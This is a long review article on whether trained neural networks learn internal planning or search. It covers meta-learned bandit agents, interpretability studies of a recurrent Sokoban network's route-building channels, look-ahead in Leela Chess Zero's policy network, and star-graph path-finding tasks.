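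Rohin Shah thought these studies should not have changed anyone's mind. The best policy for a bandit has to depend on past rewards, and reinforcement learning often finds policies close to the best, so anyone who knew this should have expected the result. He compared this behaviour to that of a Pong agent that looks at the ball before moving. It was reasonable to call the behaviour learning, but the studies reported only behaviour, so they provided almost no evidence of search inside the network.

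One reply was that an agent could hardly find maze exits quickly and reliably without doing something we would call searching. Shah answered that under such a broad definition, any generally intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning would be an internal optimizer, so no experiment could make this more or less likely. This seems right. Fang and Rajan's later work also weakens the original reply, because their network finds rewards in new mazes by calculating a direction or following marks.

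Demski at first saw the results as significant evidence of internal optimizers, then decided they were only weak evidence, because the agents might be controllers, which adjust to feedback as a thermostat does. Demski also questioned whether there is a sharp line between learning a new task and recognizing a familiar one. A weather model that has learned that rain lasts two days will predict more rain after the first rainy day. As the patterns it must predict become more varied, its forecasts will depend on recent weather in more complicated ways, and it becomes hard to say whether it is applying what it has already learned or learning something new.

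The evidence so far fits control better than search. A bandit agent can do very well by keeping counts and applying a fixed rule to them, and no experiment here found a network scoring alternative plans. Such agents could still be harmful. Demski worried that a learned reinforcement-learning algorithm, unlike a thermostat, could adapt to new situations and come up with clever behaviour.

Bandits and the two-step task are also poor tests for planning, because where each action leads never changes and the weights can store it. Wang and colleagues expected more varied tasks to produce more explicit planning. They cited earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes approximated dynamic programming, a method that calculates the value of each position from the values of its neighbours. When the walls move from one level to the next, the network has to work out where its actions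 lead while playing.

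## How does a network trained on Sokoban plan its moves?

Every Sokoban level has its own arrangement of walls, boxes and targets, and many mistakes are permanent. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box in a narrow corridor may cut the player off from the rest of the level. Even deciding whether a level can be solved is PSPACE-complete, which puts large levels among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

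### The network and its training

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network used in most of this research. Earlier teams had designed networks whose structure copied a planning method, such as tree search. Guez and colleagues used only standard components, so the network had to learn any planning from reward.

The core of the network is a stack of three convolutional memory layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. One of those numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a channel, which is like a map of the board. The three layers have 96 channels in total. A layer updates each square from the values on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Most information therefore spreads by one square per layer, although a shortcut also gives every square a summary of the whole board.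 The network runs through the stack three times before each move and keeps its memory for the next move.

Taufeeque and colleagues retrained this network in 2024 and published the result. The project grew out of work on a smaller maze-solving network, described in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. They trained the Sokoban network for two billion steps on 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area surrounded by walls. They used the original reward scheme, with a penalty of 0.1 points per step, although Guez and colleagues give the penalty as 0.01. The trained network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels, which are those that a weaker network without memory had failed ten times.

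### Behaviour that suggests planning

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time. Their network coped with new situations better than every alternative they tried, including those with planning built in. The table shows the share of ordinary test levels solved after a billion training steps.

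| Network | Levels solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Three memory layers, run three times | 99 |
| ResNet (a deep network without memory) | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | 92 |
| I2A (simulates future positions) | 84 |
| Memory layers without a spatial layout | 74 |
| ATreeC (built-in tree search) | 57 |
| VIN (built-in dynamic programming) | 56 |

The network also lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes, though it had trained on levels with four. When Guez and colleagues restricted training to 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer, run once per move. The larger network evidently used its extra capacity for something more general than memorizing levels.

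Up to ten extra thinking steps at the start also raised success on medium levels by about 5%, close to the 4.7% that Taufeeque and colleagues later measured with six steps. The version without a spatial layout did not improve. But a ResNet with no memory solves 96% of ordinary levels, so good play on those levels reveals little about the method behind it.

### Plans in the activations

Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of the network for 250 million steps. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if that would not happen. Probes that read only the activations at a square did almost as well as probes that also read its neighbours, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at that square.

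The predictions for the whole board form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes contain fewer mistakes than the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans the pushes first and then fits the agent's path around them.

The routes also develop over time, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several can develop at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. When they held the agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra passes through the stack.

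To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then edited the activations to mark the short route as "never" and to add a single arrow at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route, both after these edits and after edits of similar size in random directions.

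| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edit supplied only the first arrow of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the probes detect a new connected route after the edit, which makes it unlikely that the edits only changed the agent's first move. The evidence for box routes in the first layer is weaker, because random edits worked more than half as often as the targeted ones.

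Bush and colleagues also saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The versions whose plans could be decoded most accurately with probes improved most when given thinking steps. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation is modest evidence by itself, but it fits the experiments in which editing the plan changed the agent's behaviour.

### How far ahead the plans reach

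Bush and colleagues made their edits on simple levels they had designed. Taufeeque and colleagues used the hardest standard levels, where pushing each box greedily towards a target fails. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

Editing the activations to change one of these pushes worked 49.3% of the time on average. Many of the failed edits would have made the level unsolvable, for instance by pushing a box against a wall it would later have to leave. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also calculated a best case. They tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if the agent followed any of them without an obvious deadlock. By this measure the edits worked 82.5% of the time, partly because each case gets three chances. The 49.3% figure probably understates the plan's influence, because the edit changed only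 the box's current square and left the rest of the old plan in place.

The agent can change its plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor route on it for a few moves and then stopped, it usually worked out a better route and followed that.

### Pacing to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, even though it loses 0.1 points per step and the circle leaves the level unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to pace because the extra steps give the network time to improve its plan.

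A four-step circle loses the agent 0.4 points, while finishing a level earns 10. If we ignore the discount that training applies to later rewards, the circle only has to raise the chance of finishing by 4 percentage points to make up for this loss. The true threshold is lower, because an agent stuck in a ruined level keeps losing 0.1 points per step until time runs out.

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 circles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, they compared the plan at the start of a circle with the plan at the same point in other games. They scored plans by F1, which combines the share of predicted pushes that happen with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts. A perfect plan scores 100. Plans scored 51 at the start of a circle and 68 otherwise, so the agent tends to circle when its plan is poor. Plans also improved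 faster during circles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 at other times.

Thinking steps can replace the pacing. When the network received six at the start of a level, about 75% of early circles disappeared. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that 82% of circles disappeared when the network received one thinking step for each step of the circle it was about to walk. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it had originally made after walking the circle.

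In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could choose to stand still. When standing still was penalized less than moving, the agents stood still more and walked in fewer circles, but the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that most circles serve to pass time, but it doesn't show that the network represents itself as stalling. A probe for whether the agent was in a circle scored only 31, compared with 13 for always answering yes. A simple rule against pushing boxes while the plan has gaps might be enough to produce the circling.

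A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that extra time might only let the network extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would, without any planning. The probe results partly address this, because they show the routes becoming longer and more accurate during thinking steps. Thinking also changes which mistakes the agent makes. In levels it solved only with extra time, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. But a fixed rule that never compares two routes could also extend them in this way.

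### What memory contributes

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated their main tests on the smaller recurrent network, whose single layer runs once per move, and on a ResNet, which has no memory between moves.

| | Three layers, run three times | One layer, run once | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 1.29 | 0.99 | 3.07 |
| F1 of the box-movement probe | 86.4 | 72.3 | 84.5 |
| Plan improves over successive steps | yes | yes | no |
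| Early circles removed by thinking steps | about 75% | about 60% | cannot use thinking steps |

The probe scores come from different sets of levels, so small differences between them mean little. The small recurrent network forms a plan and improves it when given more time, which it gains by pacing back and forth, but its plans are less reliable far ahead. The ResNet's plans are similar in quality to the large network's, and its probe predicts pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The ResNet builds its plan within a single forward pass, mostly in the first four of its nine blocks, and rebuilds it at each move.

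A network can represent a long plan without any loop, so accurate predictions 50 moves ahead don't show that it reached its plan by repeated improvement over time. This weakens one argument for search. Memory seems to matter more for how the network divides up the work.

Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained related Sokoban networks with and without memory between moves. Both kinds used about the same computation per move and ran through their layers only once. With the smallest computation budget, the best network with memory had four layers, while the best one without memory had eight and earned much less reward. With the largest budget, networks without memory were still improving at 16 layers, while those with memory needed no more than four.

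Anokhin and colleagues then used Bush's probes to compare two networks with memory, one with two layers and one with four. At first the four-layer network had the more complete plan, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and they performed almost equally well. This suggests that the two-layer network carries its planning over from one move to the next. The result fits the prediction that recurrence helps by letting a network store partial results, but it does not show what procedure the network is continuing.

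### How the weights build a route

The probes show routes appearing but not what makes them grow. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced the process through the large network's weights. They found that individual channels already contained the plan, so they no longer needed probes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from there. They identified 59 of these "path channels", including 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions.

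Suppose a box is in column 2 of an open row and its target is in column 7. The agent has to push it right from columns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The weights that process the picture of the board first activate the "right" channel at both ends of the route, at columns 2 and 6. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend the route from each end by one square per round. The first round adds columns 3 and 5, and the second adds column 4. Extending the route only from the box would take four rounds.

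Other kernels handle turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a route tends to go straight until a wall, a target or another box stops it by adding negative values to the path channels. In effect, the network has learned part of a model of the game, namely which square a push leads to and which pushes are impossible.

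The kernels that extend a route also remove it. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value at the wall spreads back along the route and weakens it square by square, which allows other routes to grow. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking. In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could go straight on or turn. It went straight on, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The negative value then spread back to the junction, and the other branch grew until it met the route coming from the box.

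Finally, when competing routes activate two directions on the same square, each direction suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon shuts off the weaker. Some plans require two different pushes from one square at different times, as when one box will cross the square going right and another will later cross it going down. The network keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel, which this competition doesn't affect. Once the agent has made the first push, the suppression ends and the second push moves into a short-term channel. When a box or the agent moves, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan that the agent has just carried out.

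Eight more channels turn the plan into a move. Four pick out the next action at the agent's square, and the other four spread that choice across the board, where the final layers read it.

### Testing the explanation

To test how much the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that selected channels carried over from the previous step, then let the network recompute those channels. Erasing it from the 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To account for the difference in group size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the success rate by 41.3%. Most of the long-term plan therefore appears to be in the path channels, though the other channels contribute somewhat.

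They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move, with these results:

| Channels edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread across the board | 99.7 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1 |
| Box movement | 86.3 |
| Agent movement | 53.2 |

The scores near 100% are the least informative about planning, because those channels come just before the output, when the plan is already complete. The box-movement channels score only slightly above the 82.5% that the team's earlier probe reached. The agent-movement score is low partly because it includes cases where the agent is pushing a box, when these channels have no effect.

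A more demanding test of the explanation is whether researchers can use it to repair a failure. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final layers with probes and tested it on larger boards. It solved 221 of 486 human-made levels that fitted within the original size, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. It could solve one large level only after 128 thinking steps. But on a simple zigzag corridor, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on anything larger, however many thinking steps it was given.

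The 2025 study explains this by showing that path activations weaken as a route gets longer. On a large board, they fade after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the memory-update weights by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzags up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of the level with the junction. The main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but the appendix shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop and the activations become chaotic.

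This strongly supports the general account, because the researchers used it to diagnose the fault and chose a remedy that worked. The evidence is less specific to the path channels, since the remedy strengthened all the weights that update the memory, including those of channels that hold no route. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so the other channels may also help the network plan long routes.

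To check whether other networks learn the same mechanism, the team trained four more from different random starting points. Automatic labelling found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most had a clear pattern of competition. This check used activations and weights, and the team did not report repeating the erasures and edits. In the original network, the competition appeared within 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

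### Does the network search?

The researchers have changed their answer more than once. In 2024 *Pacing Outside the Box* presented the network as a clear example of a mesa-optimizer, or internal optimizer. In the accompanying paper, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches at all. They had seen it replace one route with another, but had not found two routes active at once or a mechanism for choosing between them.

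The 2025 study found that the network generates alternative routes and selects among them, at least on one level. That level has two equally good routes for one box, and the path channels initially show both growing at the same time. Within two steps, the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. This suppression doesn't happen without the weights that make directions compete. The remaining dispute is over whether the network evaluates the routes when it selects one.

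Some of the evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from watching them change. In one level from Bush and colleagues, the network first plans to push a box down a short corridor, which would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. Within a few passes through the stack, the network drops this route and plans a longer one. In other levels, it plans to send two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them, in some cases because the other box can't reach any other target. But Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand and selected the examples as illustrations, so they show that the network can revise its plans this way but not how often it does.

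The backtracking experiments give more direct evidence. On the level with the junction, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones of the same size, and the network stopped backtracking and planned a route straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for moments when part of a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions. A gentler edit would have been easier to interpret, because a positive value both removes the signal against the route and adds support for it. Still, the experiments show that the network rejects some routes because of an obstacle further along them, before the agent has moved.

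A fuller evaluation would rank the routes that work as well as reject the impossible ones. Taufeeque and colleagues say the path activations do this by serving as scores, but these scores don't penalize a route for each step. To show this, the researchers gave the network two unfinished routes for one box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route because its activation arrived more strongly. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. It normally prefers short routes only because they connect sooner.

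This doesn't necessarily rule out search. Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, extends all routes at the same speed and returns the first to reach the goal, so it finds the shortest route without scoring any. The Sokoban network gets its preference for short routes in much the same way. However, the 2019 definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and it's harder to say what the network's objective would be. The network does explicitly estimate its future reward, which Taufeeque and colleagues think it does by counting active squares in the path channels. But it produces this estimate in its final layers, which don't feed back into the memory, so it can't use the estimate to rank routes.

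In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer. In a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it a concrete example of one but say it has only "sort of a value function". This more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The network searches for routes in the ordinary sense that it extends several, drops those that fail and settles on one, but there is much less evidence that it compares complete solutions by how good they are.

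The mechanism found in the weights mostly explains how the network plans a route for a single box. The largest gap in the explanation is how the network coordinates the routes of different boxes, which is much of what makes Sokoban difficult. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and move another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the network's plan. In one level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target.

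In the level with the blocked corridor, the network may reject the short route because it would cut off the second box, or because of some local pattern, such as a box entering a narrow passage. Researchers could test this by removing the second box and its target while leaving both routes as they are. If the network then kept the short route, it would be taking into account how one push affects the rest of the level.

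## Do chess networks look ahead without a search program?

A Sokoban player only has to plan its own moves, but a chess player must also allow for an opponent's replies. Chess programs usually do this with a search program that tries out moves and replies. Many also contain a neural network that can choose a move by itself in a single forward pass. Researchers can switch off the search program to test whether the network alone works out what will happen a few moves later.

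### Learning from the results of a search

The chess network that researchers have studied most closely comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For any position, Leela's network produces a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

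During training, a version of Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to choose moves. It builds a tree of possible continuations, and at each point in the tree it follows the move a with the highest score, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give as

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the probability the policy gives the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose the policy gives a quiet move 0.95 and a queen sacrifice 0.05. The search has tried the quiet move 99 times, with an average value of 0, and the sacrifice once, with a value of 0.8. With c = 2, the scores are 0.19 for the quiet move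 and 1.3 for the sacrifice, so the search tries the sacrifice again despite its low probability.

Training then adjusts the policy to match how often the search tries each move. If the search tries three moves 80, 15 and 5 times, their target probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Training also adjusts the value output to predict the final result of the game.

The Sokoban network learned only from rewards, whereas Leela's policy is trained to predict which moves a search program favors in each position. Gradient descent therefore pushes Leela much more directly toward reproducing what a search would find, so look-ahead in Leela is weaker evidence that training on reward alone would produce it. But the training targets only record how often the search tried each move, not the lines it examined. If the network looks ahead, it learned a way to do so within 15 layers and without a loop.

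### Traces of the third move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy without the search program. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can read or change what it stores at a particular square. A slightly smaller Leela network, playing with its policy alone, has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

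Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where rules of thumb would fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded any in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 weights, gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They kept the rest only if Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

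The count includes both players' moves, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4.

For activation patching, the researchers changed one piece in each puzzle so that the winning move no longer worked but the small network's output hardly changed. They then copied activations from the altered position into the run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

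One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight that links these two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also found that 78 of the network's 360 heads mostly connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Doing the same to heads for other pieces made little difference. The network seems to use these heads to compute what the piece could do once it reached that square.

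A probe that received the first move's square predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions, because these puzzles each have one forced solution that Leela finds.

These experiments show that the policy depends on information about a later move. They don't show that writing a different third move into the network would make it choose a first move to match. The Sokoban experiments did show this kind of effect for routes. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines, so they claim that it looks ahead but not that it searches.

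### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. The layer-12 head that carries information back from the third move also mattered for the fifth and seventh. Probes for the seventh move had low accuracy, though still higher than on an untrained network, so seven moves appears to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

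The effects depended heavily on where the pieces landed. The fifth move had a strong effect when the opponent's second and fourth moves each captured the piece that had just moved, but almost none when the fifth move captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. The layer-12 head was most important when the opponent captured the piece that made the first move and the third move went to a different square. When all three moves went to different squares, patching any single head had little effect. Some heads also behaved differently in positions that soon led to checkmate.

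Jenner and colleagues had already noticed part of this. In 83% of their selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before selection, mostly because the player is sacrificing a piece. In the other 17%, the effects they measured were weaker, and cutting the one link in the layer-12 head had less effect than cutting all the others. The mechanism they described therefore applies best to sacrifices.

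Cruz's probes recovered some information about the opponent's moves (the second and fourth), but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's moves. This is puzzling because a textbook search has to consider the opponent's replies. Leela may store the replies somewhere else, or it may need little information about them when they are almost forced.

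Cruz also used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines of play. Altering the squares that matter for one line often made the network choose the first move of the other. This could happen because the network compares two lines and takes the better one. It could also happen if two separate patterns each raised the probability of a different move and the experiment disabled one of them.

### Correct solutions that the last layer overrides

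Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela doesn't always play it. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to Leela's policy, which let them see what move the network would choose after each layer. In a tournament between these intermediate policies, adding the last layer raised the rating from 1670 to 2268. In some puzzles, however, the last layer replaces a correct move with a wrong one.

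One example is a rook sacrifice that wins material. The network assigned it a probability of 88% after layer 10 and 61% just before the last layer, but only 12% in the final output. The final output gave a higher probability to a rook move that kept the material but gave up the winning advantage.

Sandmann and colleagues call such positions forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, and 23,601 puzzles that the network solves, using selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to find the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves had been played. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, about half of them in two moves by the player. The solution includes a sacrifice in 87.3%, and in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead.

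One of the 15 layers might pick the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They found the same pattern, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares.

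They also tested whether look-ahead had produced the intermediate solution. They used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice just before the last layer. When they cut the link from the third move's square to the first in the layer-12 head, the correct move was no longer the top choice in 29.9% of the puzzles. Cutting all the head's other links had this effect in only 9.8%. Cutting the third-to-first link in a second head as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, because the information can take other paths, but heuristics could still have found many of the solutions.

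To explain the override, Sandmann and colleagues measured which features of a position each layer's policy tends to increase, using the hand-written evaluation terms from an older version of Stockfish, another chess engine. If a policy gives a probability of 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to one that reduces it by 10, its average change in king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. In ordinary games, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

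The researchers then calculated the direction in the activations that most strengthened each preference, and steered the network along or against it. Steering against the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, just before the last layer, worked best. They chose the strength of the edit on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The edited network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose it.

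This is strong evidence that a learned preference for safe play contributes to the override, though the 71.7% may overstate how often the edit restored a solution the network had already found. Nearly all the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so making the network more aggressive should help even without restoring a solution. With the edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether each feature worked only because it favoured captures, checks or sacrifices. Favouring these moves explained part of the effect, but steering against the opponent's threats worked considerably better than that alone predicted.

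### What the override means for predicting behaviour

The training objective doesn't reward this mistake. On the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it put 93.1% of its tries on the correct move. The policy just before the last layer was closer to these targets than the final policy in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. A preference for safety is sensible in most games because most sacrifices lose. The network uses the same weights for every position, so the preference carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

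Adding the search program back corrects most of the errors. The table gives the percentage of forgotten puzzles in which Leela plays the correct first move, using the policy from either the full network or just before its last layer.

| Search budget (positions) | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 99.1 |
| Without the last layer | 43.7 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 99.3 |

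The full network scores zero with a budget of one position because the researchers selected puzzles it gets wrong. With more search, good results after the sacrifice outweigh its low initial probability, as in the queen sacrifice above. A network that plays without a search program has no such correction.

Researchers who find an algorithm in a network therefore can't assume that the algorithm's result determines what the network does. They also have to trace how that result competes with everything else that affects the output. A network may also work out the right answer but give a wrong one, so testing only its behaviour can underestimate what it can do. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but tested the cause in only one.

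The override also limits how far Leela resembles an optimizer in the 2019 sense. A search that chose the line with the best outcome would not reject a checkmate it had found and play a quiet move instead. In these positions, look-ahead influences the final choice, but a general preference can outweigh it.

### What remains when the search loses its guidance

A network trained on the results of a search might learn the search's method or only its answers in familiar positions. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied a related question with small AlphaZero-style networks for Go and for Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row.

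They added a tactical module to the training search, with hand-written rules that identify urgent moves, such as blocking a row the opponent is about to complete. In one version, the module restricted the search to these moves whenever there were any. In another, it only made them more likely. The module never supplied an input to the network, so it could affect the weights only through the search's choices and the resulting games.

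After training, Li and colleagues tested the networks with the module on or off. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the program found a necessary defence.

| Module in training | Module in testing | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Makes urgent moves likelier | Off | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Allows only urgent moves | Off | 26.3 | 33.8 |
| Allows only urgent moves | Allows only urgent moves | 100.0 | 99.6 |

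Training with the module clearly changed the networks, but they lost most of the skill when the module was off. The remaining skill transferred poorly. In one Gomoku training run, the network trained with the restrictive module beat the one trained without it by 17.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of pattern, but by only 1.3 points on new ones. With the module on, the program solved more than 97% of the new positions, so they had recognizable solutions.

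This suggests that the networks learned particular patterns and not the module's general rule. But all the tests still used an ordinary tree search with 32 simulations, so they don't measure what the networks can do in a single forward pass. The networks were also very weak. The Go network, for example, learned from only about 1,300 games. A larger network with far more training could learn a more general method, so the result is a reason for caution about Leela, not direct evidence.

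### Look-ahead or long patterns?

Sceptics argue that Leela has learned to recognize patterns several moves deep. In the knight sacrifice, such a pattern might be "a knight can reach g6, the only capture opens a line, and a rook can reach h4". To recognize it when choosing the knight move, a network would need to store information about h4 and move it to g6. It could therefore pass the same patching and probing tests as a network that worked through the moves in order.

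A general look-ahead procedure would handle unfamiliar positions better than a collection of patterns, because it can combine moves it has never encountered together without needing training examples of many combinations. The mechanism depends on particular arrangements of squares and is weak in puzzles without sacrifices, which fits the sceptical view that the network learned a collection of patterns. However, the same head carries information from the third, fifth and seventh moves, and the heads for each type of piece work anywhere on the board. A collection of unrelated patterns would not need such reusable parts.

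If Leela's network had calculated a forced win, we would expect its value output to give a high chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues found that in the forgotten puzzles, this estimate averaged only 21.6% before the correct move and rose to 75.6% after it. In the solved puzzles, it was 63.0% before and 88.6% after. The low estimate doesn't rule out look-ahead, because the value output is trained to predict how games actually end, and a player who misses the winning move will win less often. Still, the network can evidently represent a line without reliably evaluating it as winning.

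Leela's policy, which selects a move in one forward pass, also seems to miss a comparison that looks only one move ahead. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. A program that ran the network once on each of these two positions and took the move with the better result would avoid nearly all these mistakes.

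The evidence supports look-ahead in the limited sense that information about likely future moves affects Leela's choice of the current move. It doesn't establish that Leela compares complete sequences of moves by their outcomes, and there may be no sharp distinction between a flexible multi-move pattern and a short look-ahead procedure. The studies also don't settle whether heuristics are a better use of a fixed amount of computation, as Vendrov argues. They don't measure how much look-ahead contributes to Leela's strength in ordinary games, and the puzzles were selected to make look-ahead likely.

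A stronger test would control what the network trains on. Researchers could remove every position in which two particular tactics occur together but keep many examples of each tactic alone. If the trained network solved positions that needed both, and cutting the links from later moves prevented this, it would have combined the tactics through look-ahead instead of recognizing a pattern from training.

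## When do networks learn to search mazes and graphs?

Nobody can list every tactic in Leela's training games, so a puzzle that looks new to a researcher may still contain a pattern the network has learned. Path-finding tasks avoid much of this problem. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, connected by links, called edges, and the network has to find a path from one node to another. Researchers can automatically generate millions of graphs with random labels, choose how many steps separate the start from the goal, and remove features that would let the network find a path by a rule of thumb.

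The star graph removes nearly all such features. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. Suppose there are three branches of three nodes: 4 → 9 → 2 → 7, 4 → 1 → 8 → 5 and 4 → 6 → 3 → 0. The network receives the nine edges in random order, together with the start (4) and a goal (5), and has to choose 9, 1 or 6 as its first move. Those three nodes look alike, since each has one edge in and one edge out. The edge into the goal doesn't identify the first move either, because it comes from 8, which has no direct link to 4. To do better than a one-in-three guess, the network has to connect 5 to 8 and 8 to 1 before it moves. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) left out branches of two nodes, in which the node just before the goal would be the answer.

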